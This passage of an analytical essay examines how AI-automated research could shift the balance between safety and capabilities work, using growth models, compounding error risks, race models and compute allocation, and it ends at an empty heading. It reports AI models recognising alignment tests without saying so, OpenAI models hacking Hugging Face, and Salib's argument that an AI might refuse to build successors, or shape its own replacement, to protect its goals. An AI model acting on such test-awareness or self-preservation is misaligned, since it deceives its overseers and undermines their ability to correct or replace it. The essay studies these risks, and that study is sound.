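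Suppose the next level of capability takes $100 million of capabilities research and $50 million of safety research, a safety-to-capabilities ratio of 50%. If AI makes capabilities research ten times cheaper and leaves safety research unchanged, the costs become $10 million and $50 million, and the ratio rises to 500%. If AI makes only safety research ten times cheaper, the ratio falls to 5%. If it makes both ten times cheaper, the ratio stays at 50%. AI might also help companies or countries negotiate agreements, which would not change the required ratio but would make a high one easier to accept.

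Cotton-Barratt predicts that the ratio will peak when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent. He expects it to be low for early AGI, by which he means systems about as good as people at research and strategic planning. Such a system would struggle to build an independent base of power. It would need enormous computing power and a large secret organisation to run its own leading laboratory. It could try to steer its developer's research from inside, but the developer would be watching for this and could switch it off.

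The hacking of Hugging Face casts some doubt on the first part of this forecast, since the OpenAI models responsible were nowhere near strong superintelligence. But breaking into one company is much easier than secretly running a rival to OpenAI. Cotton-Barratt's claim is also about existential catastrophe, so early systems could do a great deal of lesser harm without contradicting it.

Cotton-Barratt expects the greatest imbalance between fields in the middle period, when AI might be superhuman at some kinds of research and mediocre at others. Before then, people do most of the work of automating research, so no field gets very far ahead. Afterward, strong superintelligence could probably automate any field its owners chose. He points out that safety research could be the field that gets ahead in the middle period. His argument therefore shows that this period is unpredictable, but to show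 that the required ratio is likely to rise, he needs reasons to expect that capabilities research will be automated first.

### Which research AI will automate first

His main reason is that capabilities research has better metrics. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, cites SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software. The best publicly reported score was around 20% when the test came out in 2024, and several models had passed 85% by early 2026. A model can't fake a high score on a good programming test, but it can behave well on an alignment test because it recognises the test. When Anthropic tested its Mythos model, probes of the model's internal activity detected such recognition in 29% of transcripts, but the model mentioned it in only about 1%.

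*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* estimates how easily AI could speed up five areas of capabilities research and five of safety research. It rates each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors, such as the quality of feedback and the need for new insights, with higher scores meaning that AI could speed up the area more easily. The weighted averages are 6.45 for capabilities and 5.21 for safety. Agent scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks, scores highest at 7.35, and alignment theory scores lowest at 4.04.

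The ratings combine about a week's work by one person with estimates from three chatbots. The result depends heavily on two factors. Better feedback gives capabilities research an advantage of about 1.2 points, but its greater need for computing power takes away about 1.1, because extra AI researchers achieve little if there are no chips for their experiments. Doubling the weight on computing power would shrink the gap between the averages from 1.24 points to about 0.15. If chips limit research more than the forecast assumes, capabilities research may have very little head start.

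Clear metrics may also become harder to get for capabilities. A commenter on the forecast points out that once AI systems can do week-long tasks, testing a new system directly on them will take a week. Many safety tests would still take minutes or hours. Pretraining is an exception, because researchers can measure how well a model predicts text without giving it long tasks. The argument also applies to some safety research, since Chen and colleagues expect harder alignment failures to appear only after an agent has worked for days.

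Cotton-Barratt suspects that AI systems will rely on simple metrics only until they understand a field deeply enough to judge research without them. He therefore expects the advantage of capabilities research to disappear as systems approach strong superintelligence. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a staff note from the UK AI Security Institute, gives a reason the advantage might last. A company can test an idea for improving capabilities by building the system and seeing whether it performs better. Safe tests of an alignment method provide less direct evidence, like testing a drug in a petri dish instead of in a patient. If this difference persists through recursive self-improvement, automated alignment research could fall behind even if alignment is solvable.

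The disagreement is about how far understanding can replace trial and error. Engineers can predict whether a new bridge will stand, but they learned to do so partly from bridges that fell down. The agents that fixed the ten alignment failures in Chen and colleagues' study had benchmarks, so their success is weak evidence about research where no safe and direct test exists. On the evidence so far, Cotton-Barratt's case that metrics favour capabilities early on is stronger than his case that the advantage will fade.

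### The dispute over philosophical competence

Cotton-Barratt also suggests that good safety research takes a kind of philosophical competence, the ability to recognise which directions are safer, and that capabilities research probably needs less of it. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, describes something similar in current work, where AI is rapidly taking over technical execution but people still have to turn vague worries into precise questions and decide which ones matter. In March 2026, Africa did not expect this to change within 18 months.

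The ratio can fall again only if AI acquires this competence. Cotton-Barratt wrote that systems approaching strong superintelligence would probably have it "in some sense". Will Aldred objected in the comments that they may not acquire it by default. He put the chance at 30 to 40%, assuming developers aligned the system with their intentions but made no special effort to teach it philosophy. He cited OpenAI's o1, which had improved greatly at mathematics and chemistry, where answers are clearly right or wrong, but much less at free-form writing. Philosophy has even fewer agreed answers to train on.

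In reply, Cotton-Barratt distinguished strong from weak philosophical competence. Strong competence covers every philosophical question, including those in metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and whether they can be true. He shares some of Aldred's pessimism about strong competence, but says his forecast doesn't require that kind. Weak competence is skill at questions that have factual answers nobody can yet check, where a clear framework helps people make better predictions. One such question is whether a proposed AI system would do something its users would regard as terrible if they were better informed.

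He gives two reasons to expect the weak kind. It would be useful for many tasks, so even mildly superintelligent systems would have reason to develop it. Researchers could also select for it by giving models questions whose answers only the researchers know, and keeping the training methods that produce the best answers.

The second reason assumes that skill on questions with known answers carries over to questions without them. Bowkis and colleagues call this kind of generalisation one of the two leading hopes for automated alignment, but an unsolved problem, since nobody can directly check performance on the questions that matter. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) reports that a company's newer and larger models are generally better at judging philosophical arguments, although training models to please users could easily have made them worse. This is some evidence for Cotton-Barratt's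 view, though rating an argument is easier than noticing that a whole research programme rests on a mistake.

Alignment training could make an AI system worse at alignment research. According to *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence*, a good alignment researcher should currently be uncertain about the nature of values. An AI system with that uncertainty might doubt whether it ought to serve human wishes, and training that removes the doubt could also distort its reasoning about values. A commenter suggests having one system do philosophy and others follow instructions. This might work, but the developer would need to judge the philosophy before anyone acted on it.

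Aldred also pointed out that a system could understand what people would regard as terrible and do it anyway. Cotton-Barratt agreed that competence is separate from alignment. But he claims that systems that are still roughly aligned when they become competent can use that competence to align their successors, which makes later failure much less likely.

Aldred's doubt therefore threatens the second half of the forecast more than the first. If weak competence arrives late, capabilities research stays ahead for longer, which makes the peak higher and longer. If it never arrives, the ratio may not come down.

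### Whether earlier systems will have worked out the theory

Cotton-Barratt's other reason for a low ratio at maturity is that moderately superintelligent systems, or even earlier ones, will have worked out much of the general theory of supervising and aligning smarter systems. Their successors would then only need to work out the details for each new design. He also argues that there must be a way to build a mind so that most of its thinking is safe by construction and needs little checking. This is plausible as a claim about what is possible at the end of a long process, but it doesn't show that developers will find such a design in time.

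Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, doubts that people can hand the theory over to AI. He calls fully automated alignment research "a contradiction in terms", because building the system that does the research is the last alignment work people do. If they do it badly, later systems inherit the mistake. He also doubts that people could usefully correct the process once AI thinks in concepts they don't have, and compares this to asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey.

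Errors could also pass from one generation of AI to the next without any dramatic failure. Bowkis and colleagues note that AI systems doing research share parameters and training data, so a hundred of them may all miss the same flaw. Training on human approval makes this worse, because the mistakes that survive are the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. In most sciences later experiments expose such errors, but in alignment they may not come to light until a dangerous system has been released.

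These objections are weaker if AI can do much of the theory before it becomes dangerous. In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith describes a possible "sweet spot" in which AI systems are capable enough to improve safety radically but cannot yet disempower humanity. Such a period is more likely if Cotton-Barratt is right that the ratio is low for early AGI. Carlsmith worries that the period could be very short, or that AI will gain the abilities needed for safety research much later than those that speed up capabilities.

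Cotton-Barratt admits that new designs could also make old theory less useful. OpenAI's recurrent depth is a small example, because it makes written reasoning less useful to monitor. But he expects general habits of good practice to still apply.

### Observations that would test the forecast

Nobody can measure the required ratio directly, but developers can measure how much they devote to safety. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* explains the figures Anthropic now publishes on how much of its research AI performs, how well it oversees its agents and how it allocates computing power. In the week of July 13–20, 2026, safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's research computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). That figure covers what Anthropic used in one week, while the model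 concerns the total that safety requires, which could be far higher or lower.

According to Westover and Sheffield's *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (2026), the boundary is also too fuzzy for any perfect classification. RLHF made models both safer and more useful, so a company could report very different ratios depending on which side it counted RLHF.

Changes in the speed of research would be more informative. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics that could help show whether automation accelerates capabilities more than safety. Cotton-Barratt's forecast would gain support if AI cut the cost of a typical capabilities advance tenfold while the cost of a trustworthy safety assessment hardly changed. The opposite result would suggest a lower peak in the cost of safety, or no peak. A near-catastrophe caused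 by systems no better than people at research would suggest that the dangerous period begins earlier than he thinks.

A rising ratio alone wouldn't confirm the forecast. Mills reports that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have trouble controlling their strongest internal models, but this fits a ratio that never stops rising as well as one climbing towards a peak. To tell which is happening, a developer could record how much safety work each new model needs beyond what it can reuse from the last one. If that amount grows more slowly than spending on capabilities over several generations, including at least one major change of design, the ratio is probably falling. If researchers have to start again after each change of design, alignment is more like computer security, and Cotton-Barratt's low ratio at maturity becomes much less likely.

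## How a small tax compounds over generations of self-improving AI

When a model helps build its successor, any research ability it loses to alignment training also delays the successor. How fast that delay grows over generations depends partly on the share of the research that AI systems already do.

### How much of AI research AI already does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that by May Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with the Mythos model as they would have without AI. Anthropic suspects the true figure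 was somewhat lower.

Models are weaker at deciding what to work on. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had chosen a wrong direction and asked its models for a better next step. A separate Claude judge rated Mythos's suggestion above the researcher's choice in 64% of them. But in 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time.

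Two outside tests from October 2026 gave seemingly conflicting results on this skill. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 and 24 experts design experiments for eight open-ended research tasks, and the same coding agent ran them all. Opus was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best expert attempt on each task. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether models could invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of that technique's improvement, despite using chip time worth thousands of dollars. A model may be good at choosing the next experiment on a given question but still poor at finding a new method.

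Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) safety report found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research in October, although AI had automated some parts of it. People still steered or contributed to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Yet in a November 29 interview, reported in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, a much looser standard than end-to-end acceleration. A company's chief also has more reason than its safety team to make progress sound fast.

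METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic with a high level of access. It concluded that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research probably accounts for most of the acceleration (summarised in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). Outsiders can't check this estimate. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

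Heavy use of AI doesn't by itself prove that research is faster, so OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) separates inputs, such as how much researchers use agents, from outputs, such as the number of experiments and scores on a capability index.

The same alignment tax slows research more as AI does more of the work, even if the training method never changes. Suppose safety training makes a model 10% slower at research. If the model's work takes up half the time needed to build the next model, the project takes 0.5 + 0.5/0.9 = 1.056 times as long, so research is about 5% slower. Research slows by the full 10% only when AI does all of the work.

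### Illustration 1: steady doubling

Suppose a careful developer and a careless rival start level, and capability doubles every six months. An alignment measure that lowers capability once, by 10%, costs

$$6 \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{1}{0.9}\right) \approx 0.9 \text{ months}$$

of progress. The careful developer is still 0.9 months behind ten years later.

If the measure instead makes research 10% slower, the careful developer makes 21.6 months of progress in two years, so it is 2.4 months behind. After four years it is 4.8 months behind. For the first nine months, the slower pace sets the developer back less than the one-off loss does, which is long enough for a company to conclude from its own experience that the measure causes little delay.

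The gap in capability grows too. After two years, the rival is 16 times as capable as at the start and the careful developer about 12 times, which leaves the careful developer 24% behind. After four years, the figures are 256 and 147, a gap of 43%.

### Illustration 2: growth that speeds itself up

Doubling at a steady rate may be too mild an assumption if more capable systems are also better at raising capability. A more extreme one is

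$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^2, \qquad A(0) = 1$$

where $A$ is capability and $t$ is time. Under this equation $1/A$ falls at a constant rate of 1, so $A = 1/(1-t)$, which grows without limit as $t$ approaches 1. For a developer whose research is 10% slower, $1/A$ falls at a rate of 0.9 and $A = 1/(1-0.9t)$.

| Time | Rival's capability | Capability of a developer 10% slower |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.8 |
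| 0.9 | 10 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 9.2 |
| 1 | no limit | 10 |

Real capability can't become infinite, because chips, energy or ideas would run out first and the equation would stop applying. But before then, a small handicap turns into an enormous gap in capability. The careful developer reaches each level only 11% later than its rival. If the rival's curve diverges after two years, the careful developer's diverges 2.7 months later, and in that time the rival could be vastly more powerful.

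A one-off loss now matters too. A developer that starts at $A = 0.9$ and then researches at full speed is only at $A = 9$ when its rival's curve diverges, slightly worse off than the developer that researches more slowly.

Under this equation, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, but recent progress has not sped up nearly that much. Anthropic measures its models by how long a person would need to do the software tasks they can complete. Claude Opus 3 could do tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, Sonnet 3.7 could do tasks of an hour and a half a year later, and Opus 4.6 could do twelve-hour tasks a year after that. This is about 4.5 doublings in the first year and three in the second. Three models are too few to show a slowdown, and Anthropic says the doubling time across the field has fallen from seven months to four. But if each doubling had taken half as long as the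 last, the doubling time would have fallen about 180-fold over those two years.

### Whether more research effort keeps paying off

Economists have a standard way of describing the cases between these extremes. In a model that Charles Jones published in 1995, progress depends on research effort $L$ and on what people have already discovered:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{\phi} L^{\lambda}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is usually below 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent $\phi$ is negative if earlier discoveries leave only harder ones. If AI systems supply the effort in proportion to their capability, the equation becomes $dA/dt = A^{\phi+\lambda}$. Capability doubles at regular intervals if $\phi+\lambda$ is 1, and a value of 2 gives the runaway case.

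If the sum is below 1, the developer's percentage growth rate keeps falling, and the tax stops compounding. With a sum of 0.5, the rival's capability is $(1 + 0.5t)^2$, and a developer 10% slower has a capability of $(1 + 0.45t)^2$. The slower developer never falls more than 19% behind. Whether a 10% slowdown is minor or disastrous therefore depends on the sum, which nobody has measured well. METR's finding that research at Anthropic shows no strong diminishing returns suggests that the sum isn't very low, but the finding rests largely on the redacted evidence.

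Computing power complicates this further. *When AI Builds Itself: Recursive Self-Improvement and the Problem of Drift*, a blog post responding to Anthropic's piece, says that if thinking and computing power are good substitutes, a company can make up for scarce chips with more AI researchers. If they are complements, every idea still needs an experiment that uses a lot of computing power, so the supply of chips limits progress no matter how much thinking AI can do.

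A simple formula shows what complements would mean for the alignment tax. Let research speed be

$$R = \frac{2}{1/L + 1/K}$$

where $L$ is research labour and $K$ is computing power for experiments. Both start at 1, so $R$ starts at 1. Even unlimited labour can then only double the speed. Suppose AI has raised $L$ to 10. If alignment training takes away a tenth of that labour, research slows by only 1%. But if a monitoring system occupies a sixth of the chips that experiments need, research slows by 15%.

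So a developer short of chips could tolerate models that are somewhat worse at research, and should focus on reducing the computing power its safeguards use. A developer short of labour has the opposite priorities.

### Illustration 3: a month of human review

Some safety work takes a fixed amount of time. Suppose people need one month to review each generation before it may start building the next, and development time halves with every generation.

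| Generation | Development (months) | Review as a share of total time | Finished, with review (month) | Finished, without review (month) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 14% | 7 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 25% | 11 | 9 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 40% | 13.5 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 57% | 15.25 | 11.25 |
| 5 | 0.375 | 73% | 16.6 | 11.6 |

The review stays the same length, but as development speeds up, it goes from a minor delay to most of the schedule. When the rival finishes its fifth generation, the careful developer is still working on its third. The careful developer can't produce more than one generation a month, however fast development becomes.

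Anthropic has already run into a mild version of this problem. As Claude produced more code, human code review became a bottleneck. Anthropic cites Amdahl's law from computing, under which the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the pace of the whole. The company now has Claude check proposed changes too, and found that such checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

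Halving review time delays the rise in review's share of the time by only one generation. If the developer cuts review from a month to two weeks, review takes up 57% of the fifth generation's time instead of 73%. With month-long reviews, it reached 57% in the fourth generation.

The developer could also review each generation while that generation builds the next. This removes the delay, but it relies on a system that people haven't yet cleared, and if they find a problem late, they may have to discard its successor too. Only the part of the month's review that a careless rival would skip counts as a tax, because the rival also has to find out whether its new model works.

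### Errors that accumulate

Review is worthwhile if it stops mistakes from passing to later generations of models. Anthropic warns that the rare misalignment in today's models could build up across generations, becoming more common and harder to understand until people lose control of the systems.

Suppose each generation has the same chance $q$ of a serious alignment failure, and the failures are independent. The chance of at least one failure in ten generations is

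$$1 - (1-q)^{10}$$

To keep the total risk over ten generations below 5%, the risk per generation, $q$, has to be about 0.5% or less. A 1% risk per generation compounds to almost 10% over ten generations, and a 5% risk to 40%, so a standard that sounds strict for one model can be far too loose for a sequence of them.

Real failures probably wouldn't be independent. Bowkis and colleagues point out that AI systems share training data and blind spots, and this applies across generations too. If one hidden flaw in the tests decides whether the whole sequence succeeds, surviving the first generation is good evidence about the rest, and the total risk may be close to the risk of a single generation. A company that has released five models safely may have passed the dangerous point, or its models may all have been too weak to expose the flaw.

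The risk per generation could also rise, because more capable systems are harder to test. If it doubles with each generation, the first generation's risk can be at most about 0.005% to keep the total below 5%, roughly a hundredth of the limit when the risk stays constant.

Repairing failures between generations counteracts this compounding. If reviewers catch and fix nine failures out of ten before the next generation starts, each generation can fail about 5% of the time and the total risk of an unrepaired failure stays near 5%. A month of review might easily cost less than making the original training ten times more reliable. But the total stays that low only if reviewers keep catching nine failures out of ten as the systems improve.

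Quality can also decline without any identifiable failure. The best evidence for this is model collapse, which Shumailov and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024. When each generation of a model trains only on text from the one before, rare material disappears first. In the blog post on drift, a program illustrates the mechanism by drawing 60 numbers from a bell curve, estimating a new curve from them, and repeating the process with the new curve. Each round keeps on average 59/60 of the previous variance, a loss of under 2%, but after 40 rounds only about half is left. Adding about 10% real data in each round slows the collapse but doesn't entirely prevent it.

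Developers know about model collapse and can filter their data, so it is unlikely to ruin a frontier model. It is more useful as a warning about properties that nobody measures. A developer will notice if coding ability falls by 2%, but might not notice an equal drop in the model's willingness to admit uncertainty. The next generation would then start from that lower level.

### SAHOO: measuring drift during self-revision

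In *SAHOO* (March 2026), Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues tried to detect such losses as they happen. They had Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, improve its work on 189 programming, mathematics and truthfulness tasks over up to 20 cycles.

Their Goal Drift Index combines changes in meaning (weighted 0.38), the statistical distribution of outputs (0.29), structure (0.21) and vocabulary (0.12). The researchers fitted these weights to people's judgements of drift on a small calibration set and put the danger threshold at 0.44. They also set constraints, such as requiring programs to be valid code without forbidden imports and factual answers to contain no fabrications. A run stopped if drift passed the threshold, if an answer broke every constraint, if the risk of undoing earlier gains grew too high, or if quality had barely changed for three cycles.

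| Domain | Quality at the start | Quality at the end | Relative gain | Average drift | Constraints satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.672 | 0.795 | 18.3% | 0.320 | 100% |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 16.8% | 0.330 | 100% |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 | 0.704 | 3.8% | 0.354 | 98.7% |

Truthfulness improved least and drifted most. All 170 constraint violations involved truthfulness, including 91 fabrications and 48 overconfident claims. The blog post on drift cites SAHOO for the claim that a model can get better at code while quietly becoming less truthful, but in these results truthfulness also improved, though much less than code did.

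The trade-off also worsened over repeated cycles. The researchers' efficiency score, which compares gains in quality with drift, started near 1 and fell to between 0.6 and 0.7 by the second or third cycle. They suggest stopping after five to seven cycles, which would capture most of the improvement. This is a small tax for a developer, because the skipped cycles are the ones that would add the least improvement.

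The paper's exact figures are hard to trust. It reports that 91.5% of tasks converged within 20 cycles, but elsewhere that only 27.5% did. If the higher figure is right, most runs should have stopped much earlier, yet the paper reports 3,780 cycles in total, which is exactly 189 times 20. The ordering of the three domains is more credible than any single number, since it fits the general experience that models improve fastest where a program can check the answer.

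SAHOO's setup is also very different from one AI system building another. The cycles seem to revise the answer to one task at a time, without producing a new model. The index measures change, but some drift is desirable because correcting a wrong answer changes its meaning. The main results compare the last answer with the first, rather than with the last answer from the same process run without safeguards, so they can't show how much improvement the safeguards prevented. That is the tax a developer would want to know.

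### The tax as an AI would face it

If AI systems come to decide how to build their successors, they will have to align those successors with some set of goals, and they too may need substantial resources to do it. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that many would choose not to build successors. Salib, a law professor, applies the usual argument for fearing advanced AI to the AI itself, reasoning that a more capable successor with different goals threatens its creator, whether human or machine.

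In Salib's example, an AI that makes paper clips builds a stronger AI to collect steel, and the stronger one starts to dismantle the hardware the first one runs on. Giving both systems the same goal may not help, because if each gets credit only for the paper clips it makes itself, they still compete for the same steel.

The argument depends on the order in which an AI gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger, and aligning the improved version. An AI with the first two but not the third has good reason to delay improving itself. Salib expects AI of roughly human ability to be in that position, because people can already see the danger and haven't solved alignment. Progress would then level off for a time near human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". Competition might push AI systems to continue anyway, as it may be doing with people, but Salib cites work in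 algorithmic game theory suggesting that AI systems could cooperate more easily than people can.

This would be good news for a careful developer, since its rivals' systems would insist on doing the alignment work even if the rivals didn't. So far there is little sign of this. Claude models write most of Anthropic's code, and Sonnet 5 helped to train a more capable Opus model when researchers asked it to. These examples don't refute Salib's argument, which concerns systems with lasting goals of their own, because current models may not have any. But a model without such goals has no reason to hold back, and a model that simply does what its developer wants will build a successor on request. Salib's argument therefore applies only to systems that are already misaligned to some degree and can refuse.

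Refusing to help build a successor may not protect a model, either. If the developer will replace it within months anyway, the model might prefer to take part and influence its replacement. Salib's argument is stronger for an AI that controls its own future than for one that a company can retrain or switch off.

Mathematical logic contains a purer form of the difficulty, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described in 2013. Imagine an AI that builds a successor only if it can prove that the successor will act safely. The successor will also act on proofs, so the first AI needs to know that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. If both reason within the same formal theory $T$, this amounts to $T$ vouching for its own proofs. Löb's theorem rules that out:

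$$\text{if } T \vdash (\Box P \rightarrow P), \text{ then } T \vdash P$$

Here $\Box P$ means that $T$ can prove $P$. $T$ can prove "if $T$ can prove $P$, then $P$ is true" only for statements $P$ that it can already prove. A consistent theory therefore can't prove in general that its own reasoning is sound, and an AI that required such a proof might reject even an obviously safe upgrade. Researchers have found partial ways around this obstacle. Its relevance to neural networks is doubtful, because nobody expects them to require a proof before acting, but it does suggest that no AI will be certain about its successor, however much checking it does.

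*Alignment might be hard for us and easy for them* (frmsaul, December 2026) replies to arguments like Salib's. It accepts that AI systems might slow down for fear of their successors, but describes ways they could still build them even if alignment is hard for people. One is that machine values may be "wider" than human ones, just as robots can work in a much wider range of temperatures than people find comfortable. Many people would find a future terrible if it had almost everything they care about but everyone lived the same simulated life, but an AI might be content with a successor that only roughly shares its goals.

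Small differences in tolerance could matter a great deal. Suppose a successor has ten independent traits, and its maker accepts it only if each trait falls within a certain range. A maker whose ranges are twice as wide accepts up to $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times as many possible successors. An AI with wider ranges than people have could therefore use alignment methods that are less precise and take fewer resources than the ones people would need.

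There is no evidence yet about how wide a range of values an AI would accept in its successors, and an AI that wants to maximise one exact quantity might be less tolerant than any person. But if frmsaul is right that AI systems would find alignment easier because they are more tolerant, that advantage would not help them align successors with human values, as greater skill could. A misaligned AI would face a small alignment tax when passing on its own loose goals, while an AI working faithfully for people would still have to hit the narrower target.

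### Whether 5% of the resources would be enough

Even an AI that is willing to align its successors needs the resources to do it. Suppose a company hands its research over to trustworthy AI systems but tells them to devote 95% of their resources to capabilities and 5% to keeping later systems aligned. Anthropic devoted 6% of its research computing to safety in one week of July, which suggests that such a split is realistic. The 5% would come on top of alignment work the company would want done anyway, such as stopping models from cheating in training.

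Let $\Delta C$ be the research needed to reach the next level of capability, and $\Delta S$ the research needed to make systems at that level as trustworthy as the present ones. Alignment keeps up if

$$\frac{\Delta S}{\Delta C} \leq \frac{5}{95} \approx 5.3\%$$

This is the ratio from Cotton-Barratt's model, applied only to the next step, so speeding up all research equally doesn't change it. A huge supply of AI labour is reassuring only if the company has set aside more of it for alignment, relative to capabilities, than alignment needs.

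More labour may also help little if the work has to happen in sequence. Suppose the next level needs ten years of consecutive thought about alignment, and AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so they need 2.4 months. If the capabilities researchers reach that level in one month, adding a million more copies to the alignment team won't let it finish in time, but pausing capabilities work for about six weeks would.

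Slow progress in capabilities would give the alignment team more time, but this may help less than it seems. The most likely causes of slow progress are that small experiments give misleading results and theory predicts poorly, and both would slow alignment too. Alignment has the added difficulty that a system secretly pursuing power will try to keep researchers from studying it. But researchers can improve oversight and methods for reading a model's internal activity without having such a system to study.

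All of this assumes that the first systems in charge are trustworthy. According to Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, they would have to remain corrigible, meaning that they accept correction from some group of people, and pass this property on to their successors while refining the unclear cases. If a system is corrigible enough, it will help people make it more so, and small errors will shrink from one generation to the next instead of growing. A long sequence of generations would then be safer than a short one, which reverses the earlier calculation.

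Redwood Research says corrigibility alone wouldn't be enough. The systems would also need the wisdom to avoid catastrophic choices, and each generation would have to be wiser than the last, probably by more than ordinary capabilities work would achieve. That extra improvement would have to come out of the 5%, and it is hard to measure. Systems that neglected it could produce excellent capabilities research for several generations before anyone noticed.

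## Race models and the proposal to spend a lead on safety

If 5% of a company's resources is too little to keep later systems aligned, the company can spend more, but that leaves less for staying ahead of its rivals. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager modelled this choice in 2023, and Jensen explains the results in *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*. In the model, rival developers each split their spending between safety, which determines how likely a disaster is, and performance, which determines how well they compete.

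### How rivals settle on a level of safety

The solution to the model is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices such that no developer could do better by changing only its own choice. In an invented example, two developers each spend 20% of their budget on safety. If either could gain by cutting this to 15%, they are not in equilibrium. One cuts, the other responds, and they might end up at 5% each, where neither would gain by changing its spending alone. Both might have preferred to stay at 20%, but neither can get them back there alone.

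Jensen and his co-authors asked whether more expensive computing power would make such a race safer. When the developers are identical, the answer depends on whether performance or safety grows faster when they increase spending on both in the same proportion. A higher price raises safety if performance grows faster, and lowers it if safety does. Suppose that doubling both kinds of spending doubles performance but leaves safety unchanged, because more capable systems are harder to control. Cheaper computing power then produces more powerful AI that is no safer, so a higher price helps.

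Cotton-Barratt expects the share of spending that safety requires to rise at first and fall later. If he is right, a tax on chips could make a race safer while that share is rising but more dangerous once it starts to fall.

In the model, a large lead improves safety because a developer far ahead of its rivals can be careful without losing its lead. Safety is lower when the developers are evenly matched, and it can be lowest when one has a small lead, since those behind may cut safety to catch up. A subsidy large enough to put one developer far ahead can therefore make disaster very unlikely, but a modest subsidy can make it more likely.

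Even helping the most careful developer can backfire, because its competitors may take more risks to keep up. Helping that developer is typically the better choice when its competitors see almost no danger, since they would have taken the risks anyway. Jensen thinks conditional help, such as cheaper computing for developers that pass a safety audit, is probably much better than just changing prices.

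The researchers found these equilibria numerically, for particular settings of the model. The results are good evidence that a small lead can be dangerous, but they can't show how large a real company's lead has to be to avoid that danger.

### Taking computing power from customers or from research

Jensen's model leaves out customers, whose requests also take up a company's chips. Gan (2026) includes them in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. Gan's model has a single company, which at full speed uses 50% of its computing power for capabilities research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. It covers an 18-month "takeoff", from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms top experts. A regulator wants to minimize the chance that humans permanently lose control of AI, but limits how much service customers may lose.

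The chance of catastrophe per month, given that none has happened yet, is

$$\lambda = (h + k v)\,e^{-S}$$

Here $h$ is the monthly risk from having a model with the present level of ability, $k$ is the risk from each further step in ability, and $v$ is the speed of progress. $S$ is the company's stock of safety knowledge, and each increase of about 0.69 in $S$ halves the danger. The probability of catastrophe is $1 - e^{-H}$, where $H$ is the total of $\lambda$ over the takeoff.

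Safety knowledge grows each month by

$$0.086\left(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{s}{5\%}}\right)$$

where $s$ is the share of computing power that goes to safety research. At 5%, the company learns enough to halve the danger about every eight months. At 20%, it learns only one and a half times as fast, because half of the learning needs no dedicated computing and the rest has diminishing returns.

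A chip does the same work for safety wherever it came from, but the side effects differ. If the company takes chips from customers, capabilities still advance on the same schedule, but customers get less service. If it takes them from capabilities research, progress slows, which gives safety researchers more time before each advance but also exposes people to existing models for longer. In the case Gan examines most closely, the extra time matters more than the longer exposure, so a chip taken from capabilities research reduces danger by 25% more than one taken from customers.

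Slower research means customers get better models later. It may also mean they wait longer for extra chips, because Gan assumes that the company no longer needs capabilities research once the takeoff ends and can give those chips to customers. If customers can use all of them, their share jumps to 95%, so they lose a lot with each month of delay and lose less by giving up some service during the takeoff to make room for safety. If they can't use any of the freed chips, delay hurts them little, and they lose less when the company slows research instead. The two options are equally bad for customers when their share after the takeoff is 63.5%.

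The table shows how much extra safety research reduces the risk when it also lowers the value of customers' service by 11.5% during the takeoff.

| Share of computing for safety research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5% throughout (full speed) | 75.0% |
| 14.8% throughout | 57.7% |
| 25.8% at first, then 5% | 52.1% |
| More than a third at first, falling to 5% in several steps | 51.0% |

Early spending works better because knowledge gained early reduces all the later danger. Customers also lose less, because the company has weaker models and fewer chips then. Letting the company also slow capabilities research would lower the 51.0% by less than one percentage point.

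### The assumptions behind 75% and 51%

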